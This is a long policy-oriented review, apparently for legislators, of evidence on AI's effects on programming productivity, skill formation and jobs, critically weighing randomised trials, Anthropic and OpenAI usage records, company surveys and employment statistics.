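|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | Microsoft, GitHub and MIT | Researchers | 55.8% less time (21% to 89% less) |
| Cui and colleagues | Microsoft, Accenture and a manufacturer | Nobody; ordinary work | 26% more tasks completed (about 6% to 46% more) |
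| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | Google | Google's researchers and engineers | 21% less time (40% less to 3% more) |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | METR | Participants, before the draw | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
| METR, late 2025, returning programmers | METR | Participants, who held some back | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| METR, late 2025, new recruits | METR | Participants, who held some back | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |

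Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity, including all of these experiments except METR's second. They registered their plan in advance and excluded studies that relied on self-reported productivity. The average standardised effect was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If results follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means a typical programmer with AI outperforms about 63% of those without it.

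The effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The effects in companies and open-source projects were not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between settings was significant.

The overall average is a poor forecast for any one workplace, because results vary across studies far more than chance would explain. Given the spread that Maier and colleagues report, the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie between about −0.6 and 1.3. Wittig and colleagues counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature, and judged that researchers could not yet sensibly pool the results. Maier and colleagues' average mixes minutes per task with numbers of code changes. The pattern across settings is more useful to a legislator than the average, because it suggests that laboratory results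 will usually overstate the gain on real projects.

Another limit is the age of the models tested. Of the nine studies for which Maier and colleagues could name the model, seven tested GPT-3 or a close relative, several generations behind the agents that programmers use in late 2026. The average stayed stable as Maier and colleagues added newer studies, and they suggest that better models may not be the main source of gains. But an average of results mostly from old tools would hardly move even if the newest tools were much better.

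Maier and colleagues also rated each result's risk of bias with standard forms, including the Cochrane tool. Results with a lower risk averaged 0.08 and those with a higher risk averaged 0.50, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). It is also hard to separate from the difference between settings, because all seven laboratory results received a high-risk rating. Weak methods may have inflated the laboratory results, or AI may help more with short, self-contained tasks.

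Less precise studies tended to report larger effects. This could be because researchers left small, unfavourable studies unpublished, or because small studies tend to be laboratory experiments. A second check gave no sign of missing studies.

### Separating the sponsor from the task

Maier and colleagues compared studies by setting, AI tool, programming language, participants' experience and research design, but not by funder. They had also planned to compare them by type of task, but could not find workable categories. Their results therefore can't show whether AI developers' studies report larger gains because of the funding or because of the tasks.

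Other reviews don't answer the question either. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, warns of possible sponsorship bias in GitHub-funded studies, but attributes the conflicting results mainly to the type of task, the age of the code and the programmer's experience. Michels and colleagues find that the boldest claims have the weakest evidence. They argue that biased measurement can't fully explain the conflict, because the studies also tested different tools on different people. They suspect that AI speeds up work on new code but helps less with old code, or slows people down, and they know of no study designed to test this. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that separates the effect of sponsorship from the effect of the task.

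The existing evidence does not support the simple claim that company funding inflates results. The two studies that raised Maier and colleagues' average most were laboratory experiments by university researchers, and Google's trial of its own tools received a better risk rating than either. Sorting the 16 pooled results by funder would not settle the question, because three of the four results from company settings come from papers with authors at a firm that makes the tool.

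A new experiment could show how much the choice of tasks contributes to any gap between AI developers' results and independent ones. The organisers would assemble a pool of tasks, half of them small new programs and half changes to large existing ones, and randomly divide programmers between research teams from AI developers and independent research teams. In the first round, every team would run the same tasks under the same plan, so any gap would come from how the teams trained people, kept time and analysed the data. In the second round, each team would choose its own tasks from the pool. The table gives invented results, assuming that all tasks take equally long without AI.

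| | Developers' teams | Independent teams |
|---|---|---|
| Round one: time saved on small new programs | 32% | 30% |
| Round one: time saved on changes to existing code | 7% | 5% |
| Round two: share of small new programs chosen | 80% | 20% |
| Round two: overall time saved | 27% | 10% |

The headline results differ by 17 percentage points. If the developers' teams had chosen the same mix of tasks as the independent teams, they would have reported 12%, so the choice of tasks accounts for 15 points of the gap and how the teams ran their studies accounts for the other two. The experiment would need several teams of each kind, because any two teams differ in many ways besides who employs them.

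Even if tasks explain the gap, commercial interest may have led the developers to choose a flattering task. But such a bias would be easier to correct. An agency whose programmers spend a tenth of their time on new programs could apply the developers' figures to that mix and expect a saving of about 9.5% rather than 27%. If the gap appeared in round one instead, the agency would have reason to distrust the developers' figures even for tasks like its own.

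### Anthropic's experiment on learning

A tool that speeds up people's work may also leave them less able to do later work. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, which Anthropic published in January 2026. They randomly assigned programmers to learn an unfamiliar library of ready-made code with or without an AI assistant. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that 52 junior engineers took part.

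*How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, a summary of the study, reports that the programmers with AI averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, while those without it averaged 67%. The AI group's average was therefore 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower, not 17% lower as InfoQ describes it. The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

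This result runs against Anthropic's commercial interest, since the company sells AI coding tools and the experiment found a drawback without a clear benefit. Anthropic even announced it alongside its own earlier finding, from usage data, that AI can speed up some tasks by 80%. But the finding covers only people learning something new, and Shen and Tamkin open their abstract by affirming that AI brings significant productivity gains across professions. A developer could also use such a finding to market a version of its product designed for teaching. Since nothing about the study's design obviously favoured Claude, a reader should give the experiment roughly the weight of a university study of the same size.

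The sample was small. The standardised effect was 0.74, and if the two groups were equal in size, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.3, so the true harm could be slight or severe.

Independent studies suggest that the average harm is smaller than Anthropic found. Maier and colleagues also pooled ten studies of people learning to program. When students took the exam without AI, those who had learned with it did about as well as those who had learned without it (an effect of −0.06, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24). When they could use AI in the exam, they did much better (0.76). Most of these students took courses lasting several weeks, whereas Anthropic's participants did one short exercise, so the results may not conflict. But a reader who trusted Anthropic's figure more because it was embarrassing to the company would probably overestimate the harm.

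Scores seemed to depend on how participants used the assistant. InfoQ reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. But participants chose their own approach, and those who asked conceptual questions may have been keener or more able to begin with. An employer therefore can't conclude from these scores that staff only need training in how to use AI.

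Two other studies leave the same doubt because people decided for themselves how much to use AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers 10,419 competitive programmers. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement for most of them, but not for those linked to teams for two elite contests.

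A state that gives trainee caseworkers an AI tool could learn more about how it affects their skills by assigning it at random and testing all the trainees without it a few months later. Developers' usage data is unlikely to show this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage records cover AI use on a vast scale but don't show whether anyone is learning, which experiments can measure only on a small scale.

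## Usage records from deployed AI systems

The experiments on programmers each covered between 16 and about 5,000 people. Usage records, the logs of what people ask a deployed AI system to do, cover millions of users in a wide range of occupations. Developers usually publish them as percentages, such as the share of conversations about coding. Two prominent examples, the Anthropic Economic Index and OpenAI Signals, are good evidence of what people ask Claude and ChatGPT to do. But neither has a comparison group, so anyone who uses them to estimate effects on jobs or productivity has to rely on assumptions.

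### How a conversation becomes a statistic

If a benefits caseworker asks Claude to draft a letter explaining why the agency refused a claim, the request affects the statistics only if it is sampled. For its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) took a random million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software, all from one week in November 2025.

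Claude reads each conversation, so that no employee has to, and answers a fixed list of questions about it. It picks the closest task in O*NET, the U.S. Labor Department's database of occupations and their tasks, and judges whether the request was for work, coursework or personal reasons. It also judges whether the conversation succeeded and estimates how long the task would have taken a person without AI. Anthropic combines the answers from about a million conversations, discards any country or task with too few conversations or accounts, and publishes the results as percentages.

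OpenAI described a similar process in its guide to the first version of Signals, which drew on 100,000 messages a month from adults with consumer accounts. Software removes identifying details before a model classifies each message, and OpenAI adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can infer an individual message from them. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), the October 2026 version, has a licence that lets anyone reuse it. It sorts work into 165 broad activities, while Anthropic uses thousands of specific tasks.

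The two companies' percentages are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts conversations on Claude.ai and OpenAI counts messages. If someone sends 20 messages in one conversation about a work report and one message in each of five conversations about recipes, work makes up 80% of the messages but 17% of the conversations.

Detailed breakdowns can also rely on very little data. About a third of consumer ChatGPT messages concern work. If OpenAI still sampled 100,000 messages a month, dividing the work messages among 165 activities in 100 countries would leave an average of about two messages per activity in each country. OpenAI warns that its finer breakdowns are more variable, and anyone comparing small countries should find out how many messages each figure is based on.

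Analyzing more conversations does not correct for a model that misreads them. Anthropic compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai transcripts that users had submitted with feedback, and dropped the questions on which Claude did badly. It calls the remaining measures "directionally accurate" and warns against treating them as exact. People who send feedback may have unusual conversations, so the test gives only a rough idea of how often Claude misreads others.

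### When the customers or the product change

Work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer ChatGPT requests, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). A legislator can't conclude from this that workers are losing interest in AI, because the data leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool (OpenAI, *Signals individual data*, 2026). When an employer buys ChatGPT Enterprise, its staff's work messages disappear from the consumer figures. The number of work messages on consumer accounts may also have grown, as it would have if total messages rose by more than 60%. Nobody can work out the total from the first version of the Signals files, which gave only shares and rankings.

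Claude's records have likewise changed in ways that need not mean anyone's job changed. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic (2026) attributes this partly to programmers moving to Claude Code, a coding tool whose traffic appears in the API data. Claude Code splits a piece of work into many small requests, which the classifier labels as separate tasks. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up.

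Anthropic also tracks whether people hand Claude a whole task, which it calls automation, or work through the task with it, which it calls augmentation. In August 2025 automation overtook augmentation on Claude.ai, by about 49% to 47%. By November augmentation led again, by 52% to 45%. Anthropic suggests that new features may have encouraged people to collaborate more. It had also changed the version of Claude that sorted the conversations, though it says such changes usually have modest effects. Anthropic now calls the August figure a spike, so a committee that had planned around it would have relied on a temporary rise.

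Short samples make it easy to mistake a passing change for a trend. In January Anthropic estimated from three months of data that use of Claude per person would even out across US states in two to five years. With another three months of data, it changed the estimate to five to nine years. The company began sampling continuously for its June 2026 report and found that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to almost half at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week sample taken then would have made accountants look far more dependent on Claude than they are.

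The customers of one AI company are also a poor sample of the workforce. Computer and mathematical tasks account for about a third of Claude.ai conversations, but computer and mathematical occupations employ only 4% of American workers. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions is the most common use of ChatGPT at work in the United States, at 21.6% of requests, while computer tasks have fallen to 6.7%. The two products attract different people, and the companies sort requests differently, so neither pattern represents how Americans in general use AI.

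Inferring someone's occupation from a request is also risky. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* set aside activities common to many jobs, such as writing and scheduling, and found that 43.5% of the remaining messages concerned tasks from an occupation other than the user's own. When a shopkeeper asks for help with a lease, a system that matches requests to task lists will probably record legal work, although no lawyer was involved.

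The Anthropic Economic Index reports that AI has been used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs. A task counts if it appears just 15 times in a sample of a million conversations, even if the people asking don't hold that job. The figure also combines all of Anthropic's reports, so a task still counts after people stop bringing it to Claude. The finding is a reasonable measure of how widely people have tried Claude, but it does not show that half of all jobs now depend on AI.

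OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* presented a large study of ChatGPT use, published in September 2025, as evidence of "economic value being created through both personal and professional use". The usage records could show that people used ChatGPT for work and kept coming back, which suggests that they found it useful. To measure how much value ChatGPT created, OpenAI would also have needed to know what those people would have done without it.

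### From a draft letter to national productivity

For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (November 2025), Anthropic used Claude to read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it had taken with Claude. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 1.4 hours on average without AI, and using Claude reduced that time by about 80%. Anthropic then calculated that current AI models could raise annual growth in US labour productivity (output per hour worked) by 1.8 percentage points for a decade, roughly doubling the recent rate.

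Suppose Claude estimates that the caseworker's letter would have taken an hour to write alone and took 12 minutes with help. The work went five times as fast, so Anthropic's method would record a gain of 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5. For each O*NET task, Anthropic calculates this gain from the typical time estimates, then multiplies it by the share of the occupation's time spent on the task and by the occupation's share of all US wages. It then adds up the results for every task, counting those that do not appear in the sample as zero.

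If every task in the sample had the same 80% time saving, those tasks would need to make up about 11% of paid work to produce Anthropic's result. Multiplying 0.11 by 1.61, the natural log of the fivefold speedup, gives 0.18, or 18% over the decade, which is 1.8 percentage points a year. Some of the inputs are public, but the most important ones are Claude's own estimates.

| Input | Where Anthropic got it | What an outsider would need to test it |
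|---|---|---|
| Time the task takes without AI | Claude's estimate | A study that times people doing the task |
| Time the task takes with AI | Claude's estimate from the conversation | The raw logs, and a record of what users did afterwards |
| Share of a job spent on each task | Claude's estimate | A survey of workers |
| Each occupation's share of US wages | Official statistics | Public data |
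| Which O*NET task a conversation belongs to | Claude's classification | The raw logs |
| How many conversations a task needs before it counts | Anthropic's choice | The released data |
| How workers use the time they save | A standard economic model | Other values in the same model, then evidence from workplaces |
| Everyone adopts AI within ten years | Assumption | Ten years of adoption data |

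Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with known completion times. The rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44 for Claude's estimates and 0.50 for the programmers' own. Anthropic describes Claude as only slightly worse than the programmers, which is fair for ranking tasks by length. But the gap was wider for the correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and actual times, which was 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the programmers.

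A correlation also can't show whether the estimates are too high overall, because doubling every estimate wouldn't change the correlation. Anthropic reports that Claude tended to overestimate. If the caseworker's letter would really have taken half an hour, Claude saved 60% of the time rather than 80%. An error of that size across all tasks would reduce the 1.8 points to about 1.0.

The logs also don't cover work done after the conversation ends. If the caseworker spends another 18 minutes checking the letter against the file and correcting it, the job takes 30 minutes and the saving is 50%. If every task needed proportionally as much extra work, the national estimate would fall to 0.8 points. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't account for this time and that its figures probably overstate current productivity effects somewhat. It also notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller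 savings, and in one case a loss.

The estimated gain depends heavily on the 80% time saving, a figure that Claude supplied. Replacing it with the 55.8% from the GitHub Copilot experiment would give an annual gain of about 0.9 points, and using the 21% from Google's trial would give 0.3. Neither result is a better forecast, because programmers' results may not apply to lawyers or teachers. *AI Economics* (2026) also concludes that the time saving matters greatly, based on a comparison of Anthropic's estimate with one by the economist Daron Acemoglu. The two estimates use nearly identical figures for the labour share of income and the share of tasks that AI can affect. The gap comes entirely from the time saved per task, which Acemoglu took from controlled experiments.

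Anthropic's method also assumes that without Claude, a professional would have done the same work, but sometimes the work would not have been done. Claude judged that users could have completed only 82% of software requests themselves. Helping people do new things may be very valuable, but it does not save time they would otherwise have spent. Some conversations are also unrelated to paid work. The January report found that 19% of Claude.ai conversations were coursework, and that conversations matched to teaching and library tasks mostly involved help with coursework and preparing teaching materials. Some of the time savings that the productivity study attributes to teachers may therefore come from students' homework.

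### How 1.8 points became 1.0 to 1.2

In January 2026 Anthropic revised its estimate of 1.8 to allow for tasks on which Claude fails. It multiplied the gain on each task by the share of conversations on that task that succeeded, which lowered the estimate to 1.2 for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API. Multiplying 1.8 by the average success rate gives similar figures, 1.2 for Claude.ai (67% success) and 0.9 for the API (49%).

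A developer deserves some credit for cutting its own headline figure by a third or more within two months. But Claude also classified which conversations had succeeded. A transcript can show a user's complaint, but not whether a supervisor later rejected a caseworker's letter or whether a rule it cited had changed. Each record in the API data contains only one request and one reply, so Claude may be rating a fragment of a longer job.

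The revised estimate also depends on a choice that Anthropic explains only in a footnote. The January sample was ten times as large as the first, so it included many more rare tasks. If Anthropic had counted every task with at least 15 conversations, the estimate before allowing for failures would have been about 5 points a year. It counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations, and chose that cut-off to reproduce the original 1.8. Readers should therefore not treat the result as a second piece of evidence, although the main text describes it as replicating the earlier finding.

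Anthropic chose the lower figure, even though 5 points would have been better publicity. The higher figure is also hard to believe, because it requires assuming that if 15 conversations in a million involve a task, everyone in the country who does that task could work faster by the same amount. But there is no obvious reason to choose 200 conversations rather than another number, and the estimate changes a great deal with that choice.

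The last choice is what to assume about how people use the time they save. Suppose the caseworker spends 11% of the week writing letters and Claude makes that work five times as fast. If the agency needs the same number of letters as before, the caseworker can handle about 10% more cases in a week. Anthropic gets about 19% in its main calculation by assuming that the caseworker still spends 11% of the week on letters and writes five times as many, and that the extra letters are worth something. This might be true of a programmer with a long list of features to build, but a benefits agency has little use for letters beyond those its claimants need.

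Anthropic tested this assumption in January. When it assumed that tasks were harder to substitute for one another, the estimate fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points a year, and also accounting for failures lowered it to 0.8 for Claude.ai and 0.6 for the API. When it assumed that tasks were easier to substitute, the estimate rose to between 2.2 and 2.6, before accounting for failures. Estimates based on the same million Claude.ai conversations can therefore range from 0.8 points a year to about 5, depending on choices that researchers can't settle from the conversations alone.

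Even the lowest of these figures would matter to a treasury, but Anthropic stresses that the original estimate was not a prediction. Anthropic assumed that AI would not improve for ten years, which was unlikely and would make the estimate too low. It also assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI, which could make the estimate too high. A budget office could use the method to see which assumptions matter most, but it should not add either 1.8 or 1.0 points to its growth forecast.

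### What outsiders can check

Anthropic publishes the questions it puts to Claude and the resulting totals for each task, and OpenAI publishes its classification prompts. An economist can use these to recalculate the productivity estimate with a different cut-off or different wage data. Anyone can run the prompts on a public collection of chatbot conversations and see whether the labels make sense. But nobody outside the companies can check whether the sample was random, or whether the model labelled the sampled conversations correctly.

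Anthropic loosened this restriction slightly in spring 2026. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) describes, groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own questions, which Claude answered about each of roughly 250,000 conversations per study. The company could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but the researchers were otherwise free to publish findings that embarrassed it. Anthropic could use the accuracy review to dispute unwelcome results, though it reports no such dispute.

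The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. The finding is useful to regulators. Anthropic says its partners pursued research it would not have thought to design.

In the pilot, the outside researchers chose the questions but relied on Claude to answer them. They never saw the conversations, only the categories Claude produced and the percentage in each. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the originals. Its own staff deal with this by rewriting their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not, because each new attempt would have needed another privacy review.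 They practised on WildChat, a public set of conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's more work-related traffic.

METR used its part of the pilot to examine time savings. Its early results suggest that Claude's estimates of how long tasks take without AI correlate with the times recorded in an earlier study of programmers, and that newer models save more time than older ones. These results support using Claude's estimates to compare models. They offer less support for the 80% figure, which depends on how large the estimates are and covers every occupation.

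Auditors with access to the raw logs could settle some of these doubts by reading a random sample and counting the mistakes. But to learn whether the caseworker's letter saved any time, someone would have to contact the caseworker or time a similar group working without AI.

### An investor's reuse of the Index

Other researchers soon use published usage data in their own work. OpenAI encourages researchers to match Signals to other economic indicators, and Anthropic notes that the Stanford economists who studied young workers' employment used its distinction between automation and augmentation. In July 2026 Apollo, an investment firm, combined the Anthropic Economic Index with wage data for 321 occupations and reported slower wage growth.

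Apollo doesn't make Claude, but its paper is only partly independent evidence that AI is holding down pay. The wage data are independent of Anthropic, but the measure of AI use is not, so the paper inherits every weakness in Anthropic's sampling and classification. As an investor, Apollo also has its own interests, since a finding that AI restrains wages is good news for companies with large payrolls and their investors.

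A comparison across occupations can show that pay grew more slowly where people use Claude more, but it doesn't establish that AI was the reason, because occupations that use a lot of AI also differ in other ways. Most obviously, many of them involve programming, and programmers' pay growth may have slowed for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a fall in hiring after a boom.

Suppose a study finds that wages grew by 3.1% in 100 occupations with heavy AI use and by 4% in the rest. If 30 of the 100 are computing occupations where wages grew by 1%, and wages in the other 70 grew by 4%, the whole difference comes from the computing occupations. The result would reflect a slowdown in the technology industry, not a general effect of AI. Readers can ask for the same breakdown of any real study.

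Average wages can also change because different people hold the jobs. If employers stop hiring juniors, the average wage in an occupation rises even if nobody gets a pay rise. If they replace expensive senior staff with cheaper recruits who use AI, the average falls even if everyone who stays is paid more. Researchers need data that follow individual workers to separate these changes from a true slowdown in pay.

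Before relying on a result like Apollo's, a legislator should check whether wage growth in the same occupations was already slowing before ChatGPT appeared, and whether the result holds without the computing occupations. A third and demanding test would be to repeat the analysis with another company's usage data, given how much Yin and Ogut's results changed when they switched platforms. A finding that passed all three tests would be a good reason to investigate pay in the affected occupations, but still weak grounds for a tax or wage subsidy designed around a specific effect of AI.

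### What employment and wage statistics show so far

Independent economists have found much smaller effects than the productivity estimate or the wage comparison might suggest. A 2026 Federal Reserve staff paper found that AI's effects on the labour market have so far been small and mixed, which fits the Yale Budget Lab's finding of no clear effect on employment. Unlike usage records, employment statistics include people who have never used a chatbot.

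These findings count against any claim that widespread use of AI has already caused large job losses. If many people had lost jobs in occupations whose tasks Claude can do, employment in those occupations should by now have fallen clearly behind employment in other occupations. The findings do not refute Anthropic's productivity estimate, which describes what could happen over a decade if everyone adopted AI.

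Small effects of AI on employment could go unnoticed in national figures. If AI had eliminated one job in 50 in occupations that employ a tenth of the workforce, total employment would be only 0.2% lower, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of interest rates, trade and migration. Usage records can suggest where to look. For example, a sharp rise in automated customer-service requests would be a sensible reason to examine hiring in call centres before any change appears in national figures.

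Anthropic takes a similar view of the limits of its records, saying in its June report that Claude's impact will ultimately be visible in employment and productivity totals as much as in usage logs. But the two kinds of data describe different people. Usage logs record requests but don't show what happened to the worker's job, and employment surveys often don't show whether the worker used AI.

Summary data of the kind the Workforce Transparency Act would collect could not close that gap, because nobody can match a national percentage to an individual's pay. A statistical agency could do more by asking the same workers about their AI use, hours and earnings several times over a few years. Analysts would still need to carefully separate the effects of AI from the differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't, but the survey would at least include both groups.

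## Surveys, interviews and companies' reports on themselves

Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* explains that the company built an AI tool to interview its users because usage records can't show what happens after a conversation ends. Surveys and interviews can help fill that gap, but they depend on people's memory, candour and ability to imagine working without AI. Developers also tend to question their own customers, people who get their products for free, or their own staff.

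### Guessing how long the work would have taken

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that scientists thought the same work, at the same quality, would take them 1.9 times as long without AI, which is equivalent to AI cutting their working time by 47%. The estimate comes from a survey of 251 people, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a web page summarising the research, opens with "more than 1,800 scientists", but that is the number whose ChatGPT messages the company analysed.

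The scientists had applied to a programme that gave them free use of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the chatbot, and the 251 had also agreed to answer questions about AI. Someone who expected little from ChatGPT had no reason to do either. People may also rate a gift more favourably when the giver asks whether it was useful. OpenAI published the results on the day it announced, in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, that it would expand the programme to as many as 200,000 researchers.

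The figure of 1.9 is an average over eight kinds of research work. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, gives a ratio of 2.83 for writing research software and 1.35 for administration. By those estimates, a scientist with 30 hours of coding and ten of administration would save 55% of the time, while one with those hours reversed would save 36%. A university can't apply the average to its own staff without knowing how they spend their week.

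Google asked a similar group a different question and got an answer that sounds much smaller. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), more than 600 scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week. If they work 40 hours a week, the same work would take 47 hours without AI, or about 1.2 times as long. Both estimates could be right if the near-doubling applies to only about eight hours of the week's work. Google also sells AI, so the gap probably comes more from how the questions were worded than from the companies' interests.

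Neither company observed its scientists doing the same work without AI. In METR's trial, programmers felt faster but worked more slowly, which is a good reason to doubt such estimates. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, cited in 许 (2026), *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, thinks that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are even worse at it. A scientist may, for example, compare an hour of writing with five minutes of prompting and leave out the half hour of corrections. In OpenAI's survey, 45.4% of respondents named the time they spent checking and correcting output as a difficulty, more than named any other.

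OpenAI's other prominent finding, that 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery, is even further from being a measurement. The company asked people to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, then estimate how long it would take with AI. The answers show how optimistic these scientists are. When OpenAI asked what holds back their work, 51.8% chose a lack of time or staff, 43.8% chose funding and 25.5% chose difficulty validating or reproducing results. AI may ease the first without easing the others. Google's respondents already report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

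OpenAI could have produced much stronger evidence, because it had awarded places in the programme by lottery. If it had also surveyed the applicants who lost, and compared their hours and finished papers with the winners', it would have had a randomised experiment on the effect of free access. Some losers would have paid for ChatGPT or used a rival, which would have made the effect look smaller, but the result would not have depended on participants' estimates of how they would have worked without AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) reports that, after feedback from researchers, OpenAI has replaced the lottery with first come, first served for the next round.

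The full paper, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), lists OpenAI as an affiliation for all three researchers, and a footnote identifies Chris Liao as a paid contractor. But in the press coverage, 许 introduces Liao only as a co-author from the University of California, Berkeley.

OpenAI had used the same method on office workers a year earlier. For *The State of Enterprise AI*, published in December 2025, it surveyed about 9,000 workers at nearly 100 of its customer companies. The workers said AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes a day, or 8% to 12.5% of an eight-hour day. These companies had already decided that ChatGPT was worth paying for, and the sample would have excluded any that had cancelled. A prospective buyer also needs the average saving across everyone with a licence, including people who seldom use the tool. If a quarter of staff use it on a typical day and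 save 50 minutes each, the average saving is about 12 minutes per employee.

### Interviews with Claude's customers

Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described eliminating a job that someone held, according to Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from leaving jobs unfilled after people resigned. APPSO's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, reports that nine companies had also cut back on outsourced work, such as software development and customer service.

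The companies include AI start-ups, law firms, hedge funds, trucking firms and century-old manufacturers. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that Anthropic chose them for range, and stresses that they are not representative. The "two-thirds" figure therefore describes only these 58 companies. The evidence about each company is also thin, since there were 66 interviews in total and at least 50 companies gave only one. A finance director and a junior analyst might disagree about why hiring fell, and in most cases Anthropic could have heard only one of them. People who had already lost their jobs would not have been there to interview.

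A manager who reports that a company is hiring less because of AI has to know how many people it would have hired without AI. Some companies that give this explanation might have frozen recruitment anyway because of weak sales or high interest rates, and AI is a more flattering reason to give investors. The claim is most convincing when the company had a hiring plan before it used AI. For example, one company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an AI agent began checking documents against the company's approval rules.

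Interviews are much better at showing how a change happens than how often it happens, and *Working with AI* is more informative about the former than any usage log. One company decided it could manage without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves. Neely points out that junior analysts learn to question the results by writing and defending those queries. Some law firms have partly replaced this kind of training by asking junior lawyers to review AI drafts alongside senior colleagues. A state that wants to protect entry-level training could learn from both cases, though neither shows how common the problem is.

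Many of the stories are unflattering. Interviewees described "Claude grenades", pages of AI-written text that an enthusiast sends to colleagues, who have to decipher them. A usage log might well record the conversation that produced such a document as a success. A chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions. Some managers used AI-generated reports on workloads and error rates to question staff about dips in their output. Among the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while 7% directly benefited employees and 1% gave them more rest.

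These admissions make the study more credible, but not all of them hurt Anthropic. The executives who buy Claude may not mind that most of the benefit goes to their company. Anthropic also reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI, which implies that companies with disappointing results should adopt it more thoroughly. That may be good advice, but it is also what a seller would recommend, and testing it would require comparing these companies with similar ones that reorganised without AI.

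Survey errors don't all favour the developer. One executive discovered that employees were hiding how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. An enthusiast answering OpenAI may exaggerate the time saved, but an employee who fears a heavier workload may understate it if the employer could see the answer.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

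In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. In the study, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) argue that the company could be a "leading indicator" of changes across the economy because it uses AI so heavily. They had unusually rich data. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article from the Chinese company Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), lists employment records, AI usage data, measures of output, calendars, interviewers' notes on job applicants, a staff survey and 17 long interviews.

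The best-known result is that junior employees fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. The number of junior technical staff may still have grown, because Anthropic tripled in size within a year. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce, according to *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. With these shares, if the company had grown from 100 employees to 300, its junior technical staff would have risen from about 13 to 24.

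It may still be getting harder for newcomers to find jobs, since advertisements for junior posts dropped sharply after December 2025. In a staff survey the following April, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. That is direct evidence that AI played a part, though most managers did not report hiring fewer people because of it. A famous, fast-growing company may also hire more senior people because more of them apply.

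The study has better evidence on output than a survey would, because the researchers could follow the same people over time. Engineers' code commits (saved sets of changes to a program) rose fivefold in six months. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who had not yet, to separate the effect of AI from the company's general growth, and found that output rose after adoption. But the engineers were not assigned agents at random, and someone starting a big programming job has a good reason to adopt an agent that month, so some of the rise might have happened anyway.

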